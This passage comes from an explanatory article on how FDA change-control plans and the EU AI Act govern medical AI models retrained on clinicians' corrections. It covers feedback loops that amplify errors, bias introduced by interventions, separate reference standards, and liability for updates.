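| Trains the X-ray model to detect collapsed lungs too | Yes |
| Retrains the ventilator software as planned, but tests it against a different reference standard | Yes |

If an update fails its tests for a reason the maker can't resolve, the maker has to record the failure and leave the update out.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update to Fibresolve under such a plan. The software helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and the maker used no patient's data for both training and testing. The maker also had to show that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

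Few makers have used the option. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan. Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who did the study, call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified yet. Some makers may not have planned regular updates, and the FDA didn't finalise its guidance until the end of 2024. The figures don't show how many of the 43 plans involve learning from clinicians' corrections.

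### A hospital that wants monthly retraining

Suppose a hospital uses a commercial model that marks nodules on chest X-rays. Its radiologists reject false marks and add marks for nodules the model missed. The hospital wants the model retrained on these corrections every month.

The maker has to apply for the plan, because the plan is part of the device's authorisation. With invented figures, it might promise the following:

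- **Change:** Each month, the maker retrains the model on the hospital's new films and corrections. The aim is to raise sensitivity from 85% to at least 88%, with specificity no more than one point below the original version's. Only this hospital gets the update.
- **Test:** Three chest radiologists read a separate set of films without seeing the model's marks. The maker compares the new version with their readings.
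- **Release:** A named engineer approves the update, the hospital's radiologists receive a summary of what changed, and the hospital can go back to the previous version.

Under this plan, the radiologists' corrections help train the model, but other people's readings determine whether it has improved. That separation matters to the FDA. When clinicians' readings serve as the reference standard, the FDA asks in the 2024 text how many clinicians took part, what their qualifications were and what information they had. It also asks whether the reference standard's errors tend to coincide with the device's. These errors would coincide if the maker tested the model against reports from radiologists who had seen its marks, because a false mark that a radiologist accepted would count as a correct answer.

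Monthly updates also make testing harder. If the maker compared each version only with the one before and allowed a loss of one point, the model could lose 12 points in a year without failing a test. The FDA therefore wants comparisons with both the previous version and the original. An inadequate version can also pass by chance. If a test wrongly passes 5% of inadequate versions and the maker submits 12 of them in a year, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95¹²).

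The test also needs many films. With 200 nodules, a sensitivity of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the planned gain of three points could easily be due to chance. Running both versions on the same films would give a more precise comparison. But if 5% of films show a nodule, the three radiologists would have to read about 4,000 films to find 200, and the maker couldn't keep reusing those films, because its developers would gradually learn what was in them. An update once or twice a year might be more realistic.

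A model that learned from every correction immediately would have more trouble getting authorisation. The FDA will consider automatic updates and suggests that makers set limits on them. But "learn whatever the radiologists teach" doesn't describe a specific change, and the effect of one correction is usually too small to measure. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning. It is more practical to collect corrections and release them in tested batches, although a correction then won't help a patient who comes in the next day with a similar nodule.

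Corrections that apply to only one case avoid most of these rules, because they don't change the model's weights and the FDA can assess the correction function when it first authorises the device.

The rules are less settled for a hospital that builds its own model, as the Mayo Clinic did. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

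### How retraining can amplify a mistake

Retraining can amplify a model's errors when the model has influenced the records it learns from, which gives regulators a technical reason for caution. *AI in imaging* quotes an FDA-recognised risk-management standard that warns that amplified errors in an AI system could harm patients on a large scale.

Suppose the hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a month, and 900 show no nodule. The model wrongly marks 90 of the 900. The hospital's radiologists reject 36 of these marks but accept the other 54, so their reports list 54 nodules that don't exist. If the maker retrains the model on the reports, it learns to avoid such marks from the 36 rejections and to repeat them from the 54 acceptances. Assume the net effect is one more false mark next month for every two the radiologists accepted, and that they keep accepting 60% of the false marks.

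| Month | False marks | Accepted as nodules | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 54 | 36 |
| 2 | 117 | 70 | 47 |
| 3 | 152 | 91 | 61 |
| 4 | 198 | 119 | 79 |

By the fourth month the model wrongly marks 22% of the films without nodules. The hospital would report about 10%, because it counts the 119 accepted marks as correct.

The loop depends on how often radiologists accept false marks and on what data the maker trains on. If radiologists rejected nearly all false marks, the corrections would probably outweigh the mistakes and the model would improve. Final reports include every false mark that a radiologist accepted. The maker could leave those marks out by training only on cases where the radiologist disagreed with the model, but the model could then become worse at cases it used to get right, so the maker would have to mix in other films whose labels it trusts.

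### The simulations of 2020 and 2022

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studies a more extreme feedback loop. A model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. Her doctors believe the prediction and replace treatment with palliative care, and she dies. The next version of the model is then trained on a record in which the prediction appears correct.

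The researchers simulated this feedback loop with data from 31,269 patients at a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom had died. In the main simulation, every false prediction of death became a recorded death. Without the loop, a model updated every year did much better than one trained only once, on the oldest records, but with the loop it did worse.

AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy, could fail to show the damage. In one test the false positive rate started at 20% and kept rising over 50 updates, while the AUROC stayed about the same. The model still ranked patients in much the same order, but more of them scored above the threshold for predicting death.

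The rise was slower when the simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time. The researchers' best remedy was to exclude from the retraining data every patient the model had predicted would die. This discarded true predictions along with false ones, but it worked almost as well as removing only the false labels, which no hospital could do.

The same team returned to the problem in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022). Their formula shows how many labels the model has corrupted. If its false positive rate is γ, and the records list N cases as negative after staff have accepted every false positive, then

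false labels = γ × N / (1 − γ)

In the X-ray example, γ is 0.10. If radiologists accepted all 90 false marks, the reports would list 810 films without nodules, and the formula would give 0.10 × 810 / 0.90 = 90 wrong labels, or 9% of the month's 1,000. If the maker adds the month's films to 9,000 older ones with correct labels, the share falls to 0.9%.

This helps to explain why frequent small updates did no more harm than occasional large ones when the researchers kept all the old data, but did significantly more harm when they used a sliding window that discarded the oldest data. They tested this mainly on a dataset for predicting people's incomes. A hospital that wants monthly updates should therefore keep the original training films, although they become less useful as equipment and patients change.

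Larger models were more vulnerable. When the false positive rate started at 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a simple model with none, because it was better at learning the false labels. Standard techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely reduced the damage substantially. Methods for finding mislabelled cases helped little. On a credit-risk dataset, none of the three methods tested found the false labels more reliably than chance.

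Both studies are simulations, and most of their experiments assume that people accept every false prediction. The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues showed that real clinicians don't. A loop in a working hospital would probably grow more slowly, and might not grow at all if staff caught most of the errors.

### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

A model can also spoil its future training data when its correct predictions lead staff to intervene. Suppose an early-warning model predicts a 40% risk of deterioration for each of 100 patients. Nurses watch them closely and treat them early, so only 10 deteriorate instead of 40. In the records, such patients now appear to have a 10% risk. A model retrained on these records gives the next 100 similar patients low scores, so the nurses don't watch them as closely or treat them early, and 40 deteriorate.

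Adam and colleagues treat this as a separate problem because it starts from correct predictions and needs different remedies. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) showed that updating a risk score in this situation makes its probabilities wrong. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes later research in which models became "victims of their own success" and one model's effect on care could also make other models less accurate.

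The problem is worse for models that predict future events than for models that read images, because treatment can prevent a predicted cardiac arrest but doesn't change whether last week's X-ray showed a nodule.

### Keeping some judgements free of the model's influence

The Michigan researchers conclude that hospitals need to track which patients a prediction has affected. Developers can then use that record to leave out or adjust outcomes the model may have changed. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, also suggests that removing such outcomes may help.

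In diagnosis, the clinician's judgement needs protecting. A radiologist who has seen the model's mark on a nodule cannot reliably say whether she would have found the nodule without it. Adam and colleagues propose recording the clinician's opinion before the prediction appears and again immediately afterwards. A hospital would do this only for a random sample of patients, to limit the disruption. The difference between the two opinions measures the model's influence, and the first opinions can also serve as test data.

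Deferral produces some of these independent judgements as a by-product if the person decides without seeing the model's answer, but only for the kinds of case that the model hands over. Adam and colleagues (2020) mention learning to defer as a possible way to slow the loop. They object that it looks for cases where the model might give either a false positive or a false negative, while only false positives feed the loop they studied.

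Hospitals also have to check how each update affects patients. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) point out that updating a clinical model on new data is necessary but can introduce new risks, and propose a framework for monitoring those risks. An update can improve a model's average performance while making it worse for one group, or while flipping individual patients' results for no medical reason. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses plans for monitoring devices in use, so that makers notice when the incoming data change. Rules for devices built on generative models are at an earlier stage. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August to gather comments on how to assess and monitor these devices.

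### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to planned changes. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new *conformity assessment*, the check that comes before sale, after any "substantial modification". A change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as one if the maker specified and documented it at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't say how detailed this description must be, and calls the FDA's plans the most developed model to follow. An international group of medical-device regulators has since finalised principles for countries that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

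Article 15 requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. A maker that retrained its X-ray model on reports written with the model's help would need a way to meet this requirement, such as the sample of readings made before the marks appear.

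The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed all of these duties for makers of medical devices by a year, to August 2028. In the meantime, makers still have to comply with the EU's existing medical device law.

Neither the American nor the European rules require correction or deferral. The maker can choose the design but must show that the result is safe. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to override the system, which is possible without either method. But a maker can't switch designs freely after approval. In one of the FDA's examples, software that helps doctors assess skin lesions needs a new submission before the maker can offer it directly to patients, because that creates risks the plan didn't cover. A maker whose model advises radiologists on every film would probably also need a new submission to let it clear some films alone and defer the rest.

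### One radiologist's correction, another's patient

Suppose a radiologist rejects the model's mark on a faint shadow because she mistakes the shadow for part of a rib, and several colleagues make the same mistake. The next update trains the model on these rejections, so it stops marking such shadows. Another radiologist, seeing no mark, later misses a tumour in a different patient.

The second radiologist signed the report and is responsible for her own reading. The first radiologist was deciding about her own patient and had no control over what the model learned from her correction, so it would be hard to hold her responsible for the second patient. The maker decided to train on that correction, tested the result and released it. Under the FDA's rules, the maker has to follow its plan and its quality procedures, whoever supplied the labels. The maker is therefore the natural party to answer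 for the update, but that doesn't settle who has to compensate the patient. Raz and colleagues ask who is responsible when a medical AI's mistake harms someone, and leave the question open.

The hospital's legal position depends on who retrains the model. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the maker's duties. A hospital that retrained the model itself, outside the maker's plan, could therefore become responsible for the whole system. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective.

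Any of these claims would need good records. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on the principles behind the plans, treats version control and a traceable history of changes as the basis of accountability. For the missed tumour, the records would have to show which version of the model analysed the film and which corrections had gone into it. They still couldn't show that the first radiologist's correction caused the miss. To find out, the maker would have to retrain the model without that correction and test it on the same film. If several colleagues had made the same mistake, removing one correction might change nothing.

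Updates can also reveal old mistakes. If a better version finds a nodule on an X-ray the hospital had already cleared, somebody has to decide whether to call the patient back. In its 2024 text, the FDA asks makers whether they will run earlier patients' data through the new version, and whether they plan to tell those patients if the results differ in a way that matters to their care.
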